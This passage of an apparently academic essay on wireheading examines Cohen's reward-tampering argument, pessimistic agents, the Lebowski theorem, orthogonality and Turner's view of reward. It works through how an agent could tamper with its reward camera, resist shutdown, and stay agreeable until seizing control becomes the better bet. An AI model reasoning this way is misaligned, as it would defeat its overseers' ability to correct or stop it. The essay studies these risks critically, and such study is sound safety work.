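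An agent may also fall between the two groups, clever enough to find its register but not to see that editing it destroys the connection with winning. People can see the loss and still go ahead, as Portenoy's patient did when she tampered with her stimulator. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and allows for accidents, such as a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded, and that wireheading may be more common than his reasoning suggests.

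He proposes, roughly, that an agent wireheads if it evaluates an action with the utility function it will have afterwards, but not if it uses its current one. This distinction holds for a robot that cares about winning games, but a robot that cares about the number in its register will edit the register under either rule.

### The four questions applied to the chess machine

The robot built to maximise the number in its register, like Ring and Orseau's reward seeker, runs as built and fails only by its designers' standards. A robot whose goal is to win but which has learned a poor model of its register is a harder case. It isn't malfunctioning either, provided that its learning process ran as designed. It would be malfunctioning if a faulty memory chip had corrupted the model.

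This robot fails by its own standard, though "imprudent" may be too harsh if it had no way to learn what the register was for. If it had evidence that its edit would make the count inaccurate and never checked, poor monitoring is a fair criticism.

A chess machine that aims to win games might edit its count of wins because it doesn't understand that the edit makes the count wrong. More intelligence would stop it from editing, whereas a more intelligent machine that aimed only to maximise the count would edit it more securely.

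An observer who saw only the edit couldn't tell which robot had made it. One test would be to show the robot convincing evidence that the new number doesn't correspond to any games. A robot that cared about winning would correct the register and set up the board, while a register maximiser would still have no reason to change the number back.

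## The agent that cannot tell whether the reward is the goal

A chess robot that cares about winning has a reason not to falsify its register, but only because its designers managed to give it that goal. Many agents have to work out their goal from the rewards they receive. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that such an agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward itself or something in the world that the reward indicates. A capable agent would then have a reason to interfere with its reward channel, if only to find out which it is.

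Michael Cohen, who worked on this at Oxford, explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so a badly chosen measure can't explain what follows. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

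The agent might suppose that its reward equals the number on the box. Call this the world hypothesis. It might also suppose that its reward equals the number the camera sees, which is the signal hypothesis. (Cohen calls them the distal and proximal models.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both predict exactly the same rewards. If $h$ is everything the agent has experienced, then by Bayes' rule

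$$\frac{P(\text{world} \mid h)}{P(\text{signal} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{world})}{P(\text{signal})} \times \frac{P(h \mid \text{world})}{P(h \mid \text{signal})}.$$

The last fraction is 1, so the odds stay where they started, whether the agent has received ten rewards or ten million.

The agent could decide between the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the world hypothesis. No similar test could refute the signal hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

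One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would also have to receive that message somehow, perhaps through a button. The signal hypothesis could then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button", which is only a little more complicated. He would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications would make an agent disregard the signal hypothesis.

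### What the argument assumes

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument relies on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the world hypothesis far more likely than the signal hypothesis.
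4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would let it take over the world.
6. It can beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four are enough to make the agent tamper. The other two make the tampering dangerous, because they let the agent permanently secure the camera against people who want to use the same energy and materials for other purposes, such as growing food.

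The starting odds matter a great deal because ordinary experience never changes them. Cohen accepts that they can be very lopsided. Two hypotheses could explain a chess program's rewards. One is that the program gets them for winning. The other is that it is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and somebody could interfere with the computer. The second is so much more complicated that the program would never test it. He thinks an agent that works in the real world is different, because it needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, and the signal hypothesis adds little to that model.

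### A test that costs one step

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and would receive a reward of 0.8 per step for doing its intended task, or 800 in all. It considers using one step to put a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the signal hypothesis is true, it will receive 1 on that step and every later one, for a total of 1,000. If the world hypothesis is true, it will receive nothing on that step, then remove the paper and do its task for the remaining 999, for a total of 799.2.

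| Plan | If reward tracks the world | If reward tracks the signal | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Test | 799.2 | 1,000 | 899.6 | 799.2 |

A Bayesian agent weighs each hypothesis by its probability, so it runs the test. Even odds aren't necessary. If $p$ is the probability of the signal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

$$1000p + 799.2(1-p) > 800,$$

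which is true when $p$ is above about 0.4%, or odds of 1 to 250.

An agent that weighted hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, would run the test if the signal hypothesis were up to seven bits longer than the world hypothesis, or up to seventeen bits longer with a million steps left. Those are small differences, given that one typed character usually takes eight bits. If a designer could make the signal hypothesis a hundred bits longer, an agent with any realistic lifetime would have no reason to run the test. However, these lengths depend on the language the agent uses to describe the world, and the designer may not know that language.

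A shorter horizon also helps, as it did with the delusion box. With only five steps left, the test is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the signal hypothesis is at least 44% likely. Cohen takes short horizons seriously as a remedy but warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might gain by breaking the clock that marks the end of the hour.

The agent in the example also risks unusually little reward by running the test. Suppose that, if the world hypothesis is true, people would catch the agent and mark it down so severely that its total fell to 400. The average for testing would be 700, and the Bayesian agent would keep working. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that risks little reward. The total of 1,000 also assumes that nobody takes the paper away, so a tampering agent has a reason to resist being shut down.

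### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen thinks the most promising way to find new safety ideas is to design agents that violate one of his assumptions. He and Hutter had already designed one that doesn't plan in the usual rational way. Their agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), judges each plan by the worst result that any credible hypothesis predicts.

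To decide which hypotheses are credible, the agent ranks them by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that its designers choose. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent follows the plan

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward it can expect from plan $\pi$ if hypothesis $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less. In the example, the worst case is 800 for working and 799.2 for testing, so the agent works.

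That margin is very narrow, and the two plans would tie if the test took no time. In Cohen and Hutter's more robust version, the benign hypothesis is that reward equals the human operators' satisfaction. Tampering wouldn't satisfy the operators, so its worst case is much lower than that of honest work. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say it doesn't settle the matter.

The argument also works only while the benign hypothesis remains credible. If $\beta$ is 0.95 and the agent gives the signal hypothesis a 97% probability, no other hypothesis enters the set, and the agent tampers. This could happen without any experiment. If a moth landed on the camera lens and changed the reward but not the number on the box, the world hypothesis would lose most of its support.

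Cohen and Hutter prove a more general result that may cover this case. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a hypothesis that matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. So far it has predicted everything as well as the truth has, so experience can't lower its odds relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, this hypothesis stays in the set, and any plan to cause the event has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause the event is at least

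$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true description of its environment, and $c_E$ is how likely it thinks the zero-forever hypothesis is compared with the truth. The proof requires the true description to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the event to be simple enough for those hypotheses to detect. A kind of tampering that nobody has tried before seems to qualify.

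The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 1%, and the zero-forever hypothesis is a thousand times less likely, $\beta$ must be 0.9999999 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of supervised experience beforehand would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true hypothesis.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent picks one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, at random but in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor decide if that estimate exceeds its own worst case by a randomly chosen margin, or if every plan it has might get no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent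 eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The full version of this agent is intractable to compute unless its set of hypotheses is very simple. The proofs also don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would prefer people to ignore his proposals and build systems that just imitate humans. But he recommended a later design called RAMBO, which trains one neural network to earn reward and another to predict low rewards that are consistent with past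 data.

### Prudence or fear of being wrong

The pessimistic agent avoids depending on a hypothesis that might be false, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, because the agent will give up its safe 800 for a fair coin toss that pays 1,700 for heads and nothing for tails. The toss is worth 850 on average under every hypothesis.

A prudent person also worries about being wrong, but she considers how much is at stake and whether she can undo her mistake. Suppose someone shows the agent a new method that yields a reward of 0.9 per step according to hypotheses with a combined probability of 98%, and 0.7 according to the rest. A Bayesian agent would adopt it and expect a total of about 896. With $\beta$ at 0.99, the pessimistic agent keeps the old method, which yields 800. A prudent person would try the new method for ten steps, but the pessimistic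 agent won't, because the worst-case total would then be 799.

The agent's refusal to tamper also doesn't come from understanding what is wrong with tampering. Suppose the camera is failing. Under the signal hypothesis, an agent that only works will collect 300 before its rewards stop, while one that takes over the camera will collect 1,000. Under the world hypothesis the camera makes no difference, so the totals are still 800 for working and 799.2 for tampering. The worst case is now 300 for working and 799.2 for tampering, so an agent with only these two hypotheses will tamper to be safe. The zero-forever hypothesis would stop it, but an agent with such hypotheses about every new event would be equally suspicious of a better way to file papers. Cohen and Hutter sum up their results as "pessimists respect precedent", which describes this behavior more accurately than "prudence" does.

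Asking the mentor for help is the most prudent part of the design, since an agent that does so when someone else might do much better is monitoring its own limits. But an agent's prudence about its own ends is little evidence of how much risk it poses to other people. According to *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, people need to decide whether such agents should act on behalf of their users or on behalf of designers and regulators. In Cohen and Hutter's design, whoever sets $\beta$ makes much of that decision.

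### Whether the experiment is unwise

The Bayesian agent reasons correctly when it holds up the paper. It has two hypotheses that fit its experience equally well, an easy way to test which is true, and an expected gain of 99.6 from doing so. If it cares only about the reward it receives, skipping the test would be a mistake.

But the test can't answer every question the agent might have about its goal. The employee with the step counter might not be sure whether her employer is paying for walking or for a high number. If she ties the counter to the metronome for a day and the bonus arrives, she learns what triggers the payment but not what her employer wanted, which she could have found out by asking. The agent's test with the paper likewise shows only how the camera works. A cautious agent would give weight to what the people sending the reward meant, and they deliberately pointed the camera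 at a box that measures the state of the world, which is strong evidence of their intent.

A reward maximiser could understand all this and still hold up the piece of paper, since it cares what people meant only when that helps it predict its reward. To behave differently, it would need a different rule for learning its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an agent's learning should be "uninfluenceable", meaning that it learns its reward function by learning facts about its environment. What the designers meant when they set up the box is one of these facts, so the agent can't change it by holding up the paper.

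Cohen doubts that this escapes the problem, because evidence about what people want also has to reach the agent through some channel. He argues that a system that watches people to infer their goals might conclude that they acted to make things go well, or that they acted so that a machine would record human-like actions. He concedes that the second conclusion may seem less plausible to such a system than the signal hypothesis does to a reward learner. It should seem far less plausible to any agent that knows much about people, because they behaved in similar ways before there were machines to record them. So an agent that wants to know what people meant can often find out without tampering, and would be unwise to tamper.

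### Objections to the assumptions

Some philosophers doubt that advanced agents would have to learn their goals from crude signals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad is criticising the broader argument that AI will seize power, but his point also casts doubt on Cohen's assumption about the starting odds, because an agent that already understands people this well might think the world hypothesis much more likely from the beginning.

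Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that acts on it, though he didn't claim it was impossible. Language models have made that position harder to defend, because they act on written instructions. Still, GPT-4o's answer shows that it could represent what people would want, but doesn't show that a system trained further on reward would keep pursuing it.

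Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has argued that trained agents need not seek reward. Cohen replies that an agent able to master unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation as information about what counts as success, as someone playing a new video game watches the score. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever it is.

One of the podcast's hosts offered humans as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured those who left the most descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that haven't happened. This reasonably explains why training might produce more thorough maximisers than evolution did, but training would make them maximise the reward signal itself only if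 the imagined situations included some in which tampering increases the reward.

The assumptions about taking control have critics as well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do. Thorstad adds that an agent won't necessarily seize power just because it finds power useful. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. These objections weaken Cohen's argument less than they weaken general claims about power, since Cohen's agent has one goal and no scruples to set against it. They leave open whether anyone will build such an agent.

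### The four questions applied to the experiment

Both agents work as designed. The Bayesian agent holds up the paper because it averages over its hypotheses, and the pessimistic agent leaves the camera alone because it considers the worst of them.

If the Bayesian agent keeps the paper in place, it fails the people who set up the box, because the world no longer affects its reward, but it doesn't fail by its own measure. Even if it had lost 0.8 points on the test and gained nothing, the test would have been a good bet at the time, so the agent wasn't imprudent.

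This agent clearly represents the difference between the reward signal and what it stands for, since it states the difference as two hypotheses and designs an experiment to test them. It then uses the result only to decide how to collect more reward.

More ability again makes tampering more likely, this time because the agent can think of easier tests. An agent that knew enough about cameras wouldn't need a test, because it would already know that its reward would follow the paper. What it did with that knowledge would depend only on its goal. The same knowledge would weaken the pessimistic agent's reason for restraint. Once it had ruled out the world hypothesis, only its suspicion of anything that had never happened before would hold it back.

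## The superintelligence that would rather hack its reward than work

The agent with the camera had to run an experiment to find out whether tampering would increase its reward. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, would probably know already. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after *The Big Lebowski*, a film whose hero would rather drink and go bowling than work.

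*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, presents it as an answer to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Turning the universe into paperclips would be extremely difficult, so the AI might instead make itself stop caring about paperclips and do whatever machines do to relax. The post also quotes a forerunner, Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which computers gain cunning along with wisdom. Lem's dim machines do as they are told, while the clever ones first work out whether a task is easier to do or to avoid, and some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

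Bach was half joking, but others have made the argument seriously, because it would make advanced AI much less frightening. Suppose designers reward an AI for the number of smiles its cameras detect. It could cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. It could also feed the cameras a picture of a smile, raise the counter directly or bribe someone to change its code, which would all be quicker and less likely to fail. According to the argument, almost any catastrophic way of getting reward has a shortcut like these, so a superintelligence will probably wirehead and do little harm.

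The blog Slate Star Codex supports part of this view. It describes a program that evolved code by keeping whatever scored best on a test, and ended up with code that set its own score to an absurdly high number. According to the blog, the main protection so far has been lack of ability. Most programs can't find such a hack, and people can't easily reach the reward centres in their brains, but a superintelligence wouldn't have these limits.

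### Whether the easiest option is the likeliest

Bach's wording suggests an AI that wants to save effort, but a maximiser wants this only if its designers make it. It compares what each plan is likely to achieve. Difficulty matters only if it uses up resources or lowers the chance of success. The standard rebuttal adds the reasoning behind Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's pill. To an AI that cares about paperclips, even a hack that is certain to work is worth nothing, while a one-in-a-million chance of making a trillion paperclips is worth a million paperclips. People don't always take the easiest reward either. Many raise children or train as surgeons when drugs would be easier to get.

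Defenders of the Lebowski argument reply that designers reward a machine for whatever their program counts as a chess win, rather than for real wins. The machine may well understand that the count is only a stand-in, but that gives it no reason to prefer real wins.

They also accuse their opponents of inconsistency. AI safety researchers often say that alignment, or giving an AI the goals its designers intend, is very hard. But if a chess machine is certain to understand what winning means and reject every way of cheating, its designers could presumably tell it to win without hurting anyone and trust it to understand that too. If it would misunderstand the instruction about hurting people, it might equally misunderstand the one about winning.

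This is a good objection to the view that intelligence alone prevents wireheading. It is a weaker objection to the view that an AI will have some goal outside its reward channel, though probably not the right one. Training might produce a machine whose goal is to pile boards high with microscopic chess pieces. That machine would have no reason to edit its count of wins, but its designers would still have failed. It might understand exactly what they meant by chess and still pursue its own goal. So alignment can be hard even if the AI won't wirehead, because people would be happy with only a few of the many goals an AI could have about the world.

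The objection does show that the standard rebuttal rests on a large assumption, that rewards give a machine a goal about the world. Cohen and colleagues argue that rewards may not give it such a goal at all.

Under a revised version of the theorem, meant to avoid the rebuttal, an AI will take the easiest shortcut that it doesn't recognise as hacking. A paperclip maximiser might decide that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop work. One critic objected that this requires doublethink, since an AI that knows a shortcut is a hack will reject it, and one that doesn't know has no reason to look for it. That is true of deliberate hacks, but an AI that compares many plans could still choose one because of an error in how it scores them, without looking for an error. This would be a misjudgement, which a more capable AI should make less often.

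### What the wireheader does next

The Lebowski argument is reassuring only if the AI relaxes after hacking its reward. Suppose that it now receives 1 at every step, and that after each step there is a probability $q$ that someone shuts it down for good. It is certain of the first reward, gets the second with probability $1-q$, and so on. Its expected total is

$$1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{q}.$$

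With a 10% risk of shutdown after each step, the total is 10. With a 0.1% risk, it is 1,000.

An AI that sits in a loop and ignores the people coming to unplug it, when it could have done something about them, is therefore very bad at getting reward, and so imprudent even if reward is all that counts. If the risk of shutdown is 10% a step, it would gain by going without reward for up to 43 steps to bring the risk down to 0.1%, even though its chance of lasting that long is only about 1%. It might also do better by working. If honest work earned only 0.5 a step, but pleased people so much that the risk of shutdown was 0.1%, the expected total would be 500.

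The exception is an AI that cares very little about the future. Suppose it values each step's reward half as much as the previous step's. Its total is then about 1.8 at a 10% risk and 2.0 at a 0.1% risk. It would lose more than it gained by giving up even one step's reward to reduce the risk, so by its own standard it is right not to try.

Someone in an online discussion suggested that the AI could more easily change its own forecast so that it felt certain of surviving. Another participant replied that the AI would judge this plan by its current forecast. After the change it would expect an infinite total, but people would be just as likely to unplug it, so for now it still estimates the plan's total at 10.

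A wireheader that plans ahead has no obvious point at which to stop making itself safer, because halving the risk always doubles the total, from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 4,000. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a milder case, an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. It might keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, although each check would be worth much less than the one before. The wireheader has a stronger reason to continue, at least until its precautions use up more reward than they save.

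Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt. Its larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. The Lebowski argument imagines a superintelligence doing much the same once it has hacked its reward. But people could cut off that reward, so the AI would need its intelligence until it had made sure they couldn't. It could also build a second AI to guard it, and then sit as idly as Bach imagined while the second AI harmed people.

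### Whether preventing wireheading could make AI more dangerous

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, has suggested that wireheading might be a modest safeguard. Developers have to train a superintelligence, and a system that learns to hack its reward partway through training has no need to become any cleverer, so it may never become dangerous. Safety research that makes tampering harder would remove this safeguard. If the research didn't also give the system good goals, training might continue until the system was clever enough to tamper anyway. Manheim concluded that moderate progress in safety could be much more dangerous than very little, though he called this the most speculative part of his argument.

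One reader replied that developers want systems that do more than hack their rewards, so they will protect the reward channel whether or not safety researchers help them. The reader added that if a system did wirehead and made no effort to defend itself, its developer would probably shut it down and try another design. These replies leave the safety valve with little practical value, since it works only until somebody prevents the wireheading. Manheim's worry still matters for anyone who relies only on protecting the reward channel. A reward maximiser that can't reach the channel today may behave very well, but it would still have the same goal if it later found a way in.

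### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The planning wireheader makes none of the passive loop's mistakes, and if Bostrom is right, it may not lack intelligence in any respect. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can use that skill to count grains of sand as easily as to cure a disease. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

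Even a very intelligent agent might not want what is good. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, so an agent could discover what is good and still not want it. Bostrom thinks a very intelligent agent could lack good goals even if Hume was wrong. It might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be a brilliant planner that lacks whatever faculty people use to understand morality.

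Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man might still plan superbly. The AI that halves the value of each later reward is a less extreme case. Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves open whether it is foolish to care so little about the future.

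Bostrom concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligence will have the final values "stereotypically associated with wisdom", such as scientific curiosity, concern for others and a lack of greed. He uses "wisdom" to mean having good ends.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people use it as if it showed what is likely. The objection is reasonable, because a wireheading superintelligence could be possible and still never be built. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung goes a little further than Bostrom and gives tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence made with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning.

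*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, which requires only that some suitable environment exist for each pair. Häggström gives an example of an environment in which the strong version fails, much like the case of the chess robot that takes up checkers to avoid being unplugged. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does, so the maximiser obeys. A wireheader might similarly give up its goal if a rival promised to keep its reward signal high. In both cases the AI would change its goal without having discovered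 that the old one was poor.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis as unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is never free of values. This may well be true of animals, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that learns through reward, because by the same reasoning the AI's intelligence would develop around whatever raised its reward.

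### Whether wisdom implies benevolence

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find that kindness serves its interests, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. The paper argues that none of these is both likely and sufficient unless people deliberately design the AI for it. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox explained that an agent benefits from being kind when others can monitor, reward and punish it, but that people may not be able to do these things to a superintelligence.

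The shutdown example shows how this could happen. Suppose a wireheader keeps people happy, which holds its risk of shutdown at 0.1% and gives it an expected total reward of 1,000. If it seized control, its risk would fall to 0.001% and its expected total would rise to 100,000. If it tried and failed, it would get nothing. Seizing control is the better bet once its chance of success exceeds 1%. Until then it would seem considerate, but only because keeping people happy lowers its risk of shutdown.

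Mark Waser took the other side in "Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence", whose title reverses that of Fox and Shulman's paper. It appeared in the proceedings of IACAP (2011), a conference on computing and philosophy. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, an online forum post, he proposes that an agent should not be selfish, should not be short-sighted or "over-optimize", and should help to fulfil everyone's goals equally, including its own. He reasons that an agent starts with its own goals and then recognises that it lives in a community. The community has good reason to punish anyone who behaves unethically, if only by refusing to help, so the agent behaves ethically to get help and avoid interference. He also argues from evolution and history that cooperation is a stable outcome and slavery is not.

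Waser's advice against being short-sighted and over-optimising applies fairly well to both kinds of wireheader. The passive wireheader ignores the people who are about to unplug it, and the planning wireheader sacrifices everything else to a single number. But Waser justifies ethical behaviour by its usefulness to the agent, and that reason disappears once the agent no longer needs anyone's help or fears anyone's interference, which is the situation that worries Fox and Shulman.

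Waser has also proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on the balance of power. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, he wants designers to give an AI moral emotions that it can't modify, just as people can't modify theirs. That might work, but it wouldn't refute Fox and Shulman, since the AI's benevolence would come from emotions its designers had deliberately built in.

### Reflecting on the reward

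Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an AI with more general intelligence should be able to do so too.

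They compare a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. The comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion that intelligence leads agents to revise their final goals, because the general gives up the goal of winning a battle to serve her final goal of winning the war. They would need an example of a general who came to doubt that the war was worth winning and changed sides or went home.

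Müller and Cannon's other example is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Writers on AI risk expect such a program to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the program the first two thoughts but not the third.

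This is probably the strongest argument for calling a superintelligent wireheader unwise. The AI has already questioned whether its reward has to come from doing the task, so it seems odd that it would never question whether the reward is worth having.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an agent could question its goal, but argues that it could only judge the alternatives by the goal it already has, just as Gandhi judged the pill by his existing values. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", and the number of wins would be the same, the answer is no. Greater intelligence helps an agent reject false statements, so a more intelligent program would be less likely to conclude that killing everyone is bad in this sense. If a paperclip maximiser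 did move to a worthier goal, Häggström would conclude that it had never simply been a paperclip maximiser.

He describes the AI's refusal to change as steadfastness, and suggests that people are more flexible partly because they don't know what they want. He says one of the closest human equivalents is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next dose. The example shows that someone can be steadfast and very unwise. It also overstates the addict's consistency, since many addicts are as divided as Portenoy's patient was.

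Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply and call it relativism. They argue that if an agent can compare goals only by appealing to another goal, people who warn about human extinction can say only that it would be bad by their own ethics. They want anyone who relies on this assumption to state and defend it. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that some things are objectively good or bad, leaves some questions open, but he thinks the argument for catastrophe remains serious. Dung rejects the objection even in its strongest form, in which moral facts exist and anyone who judges that something is wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it.

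Reflection might not make an AI safe anyway. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse that view.

### A fact about the agent or a dislike of its goal

If the agent cares about later rewards, the passive loop is unwise as a matter of fact. The agent expects a reward of 10 when it could have expected 1,000, and a critic can check these figures without sharing its goal.

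There are no such figures for the planning wireheader. A critic can still truthfully say that it cares only about a number, that anyone's suffering matters to it only as a threat to that number, and perhaps that it has never asked whether the number is worth having. But to treat these facts as faults, the critic has to use a standard that the AI doesn't share.

Calling such an AI unwise is still more than a matter of taste. A torturer may plan carefully and feel no inner conflict, but "cruel" describes him accurately, even though it also condemns him by a standard he rejects. "Unwise" can work the same way when it means having bad ends. If moral realism is true, the standard is objective and the AI is missing something real. If it is false, the standard belongs to the people who use it, and they can still have excellent reasons to apply it before they build such a machine. Either way, calling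 the AI unwise gives it no reason to change unless it already cares about something besides its reward.

### The four questions applied to the superintelligent wireheader

A superintelligence that learns to maximise its reward signal and then takes control of that signal is doing what its training made it do, so it hasn't malfunctioned.

Both kinds of wireheader fail the people who wanted the work done. The passive loop also fails by its own standard unless it hardly values the future, so "imprudent" describes it much better than it describes the planner.

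A superintelligence could represent the difference between its reward and what the reward stands for. It would use that knowledge to work out what people will object to and how to stop them from interfering. If it never reflects on its goal, that may be a gap in its monitoring, though Häggström's argument suggests that reflecting would usually leave the goal unchanged.

More ability would correct the passive loop's mistake by making it better at avoiding shutdown, so a foolish wireheader is much safer for the people around it than a capable one.

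## Language models that control their own grades

Bach's lazy superintelligence and the wireheader that guards its reward both want reward. Alex Turner doubts that reinforcement learning would normally produce such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a network during training but need not become something the network wants. Researchers can now test part of this dispute by letting a language model set its own reward and seeing what it learns.

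### What reward does during training

Turner describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby and his friends are good company. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so he becomes more likely to go out for pizza again but not much more likely to seek reward for its own sake.

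The same should hold for a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing when it spotted and lifted the rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no more motive to press it than Gandhi had to take the pill, because pressing would train it to press more and collect less rubbish.

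One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner answers with the counterexample of natural selection, which a podcast host also put to Cohen. He adds that training selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, an agent that wants red objects gets as much reward as one that wants reward.

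Another objection comes from proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually find whatever earns the most reward. If those proofs applied to people, Turner says, everyone would end up travelling across the world to take a drug if it was rewarding enough. The proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent can do, since an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but AIXI maximises reward by definition, and he knows of no trained system that tends towards AIXI.

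He concludes that wireheading was never a likely problem for trained agents, unless someone can explain why training would reinforce thoughts about getting reward. He allows that an agent might press the button by accident early in training and learn to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, agreed in an online exchange that agents don't pursue reward by definition, but he worried that no feedback can penalise a model for valuing the reward signal. A robot that cares about rubbish and one that cares about button presses behave alike and get the same feedback as long as the presses track the rubbish. If the presses stop tracking the rubbish, the robot that cares about presses is the one that gets them. Cohen's agent faced a similar tie between the number on the box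 and the number the camera saw.

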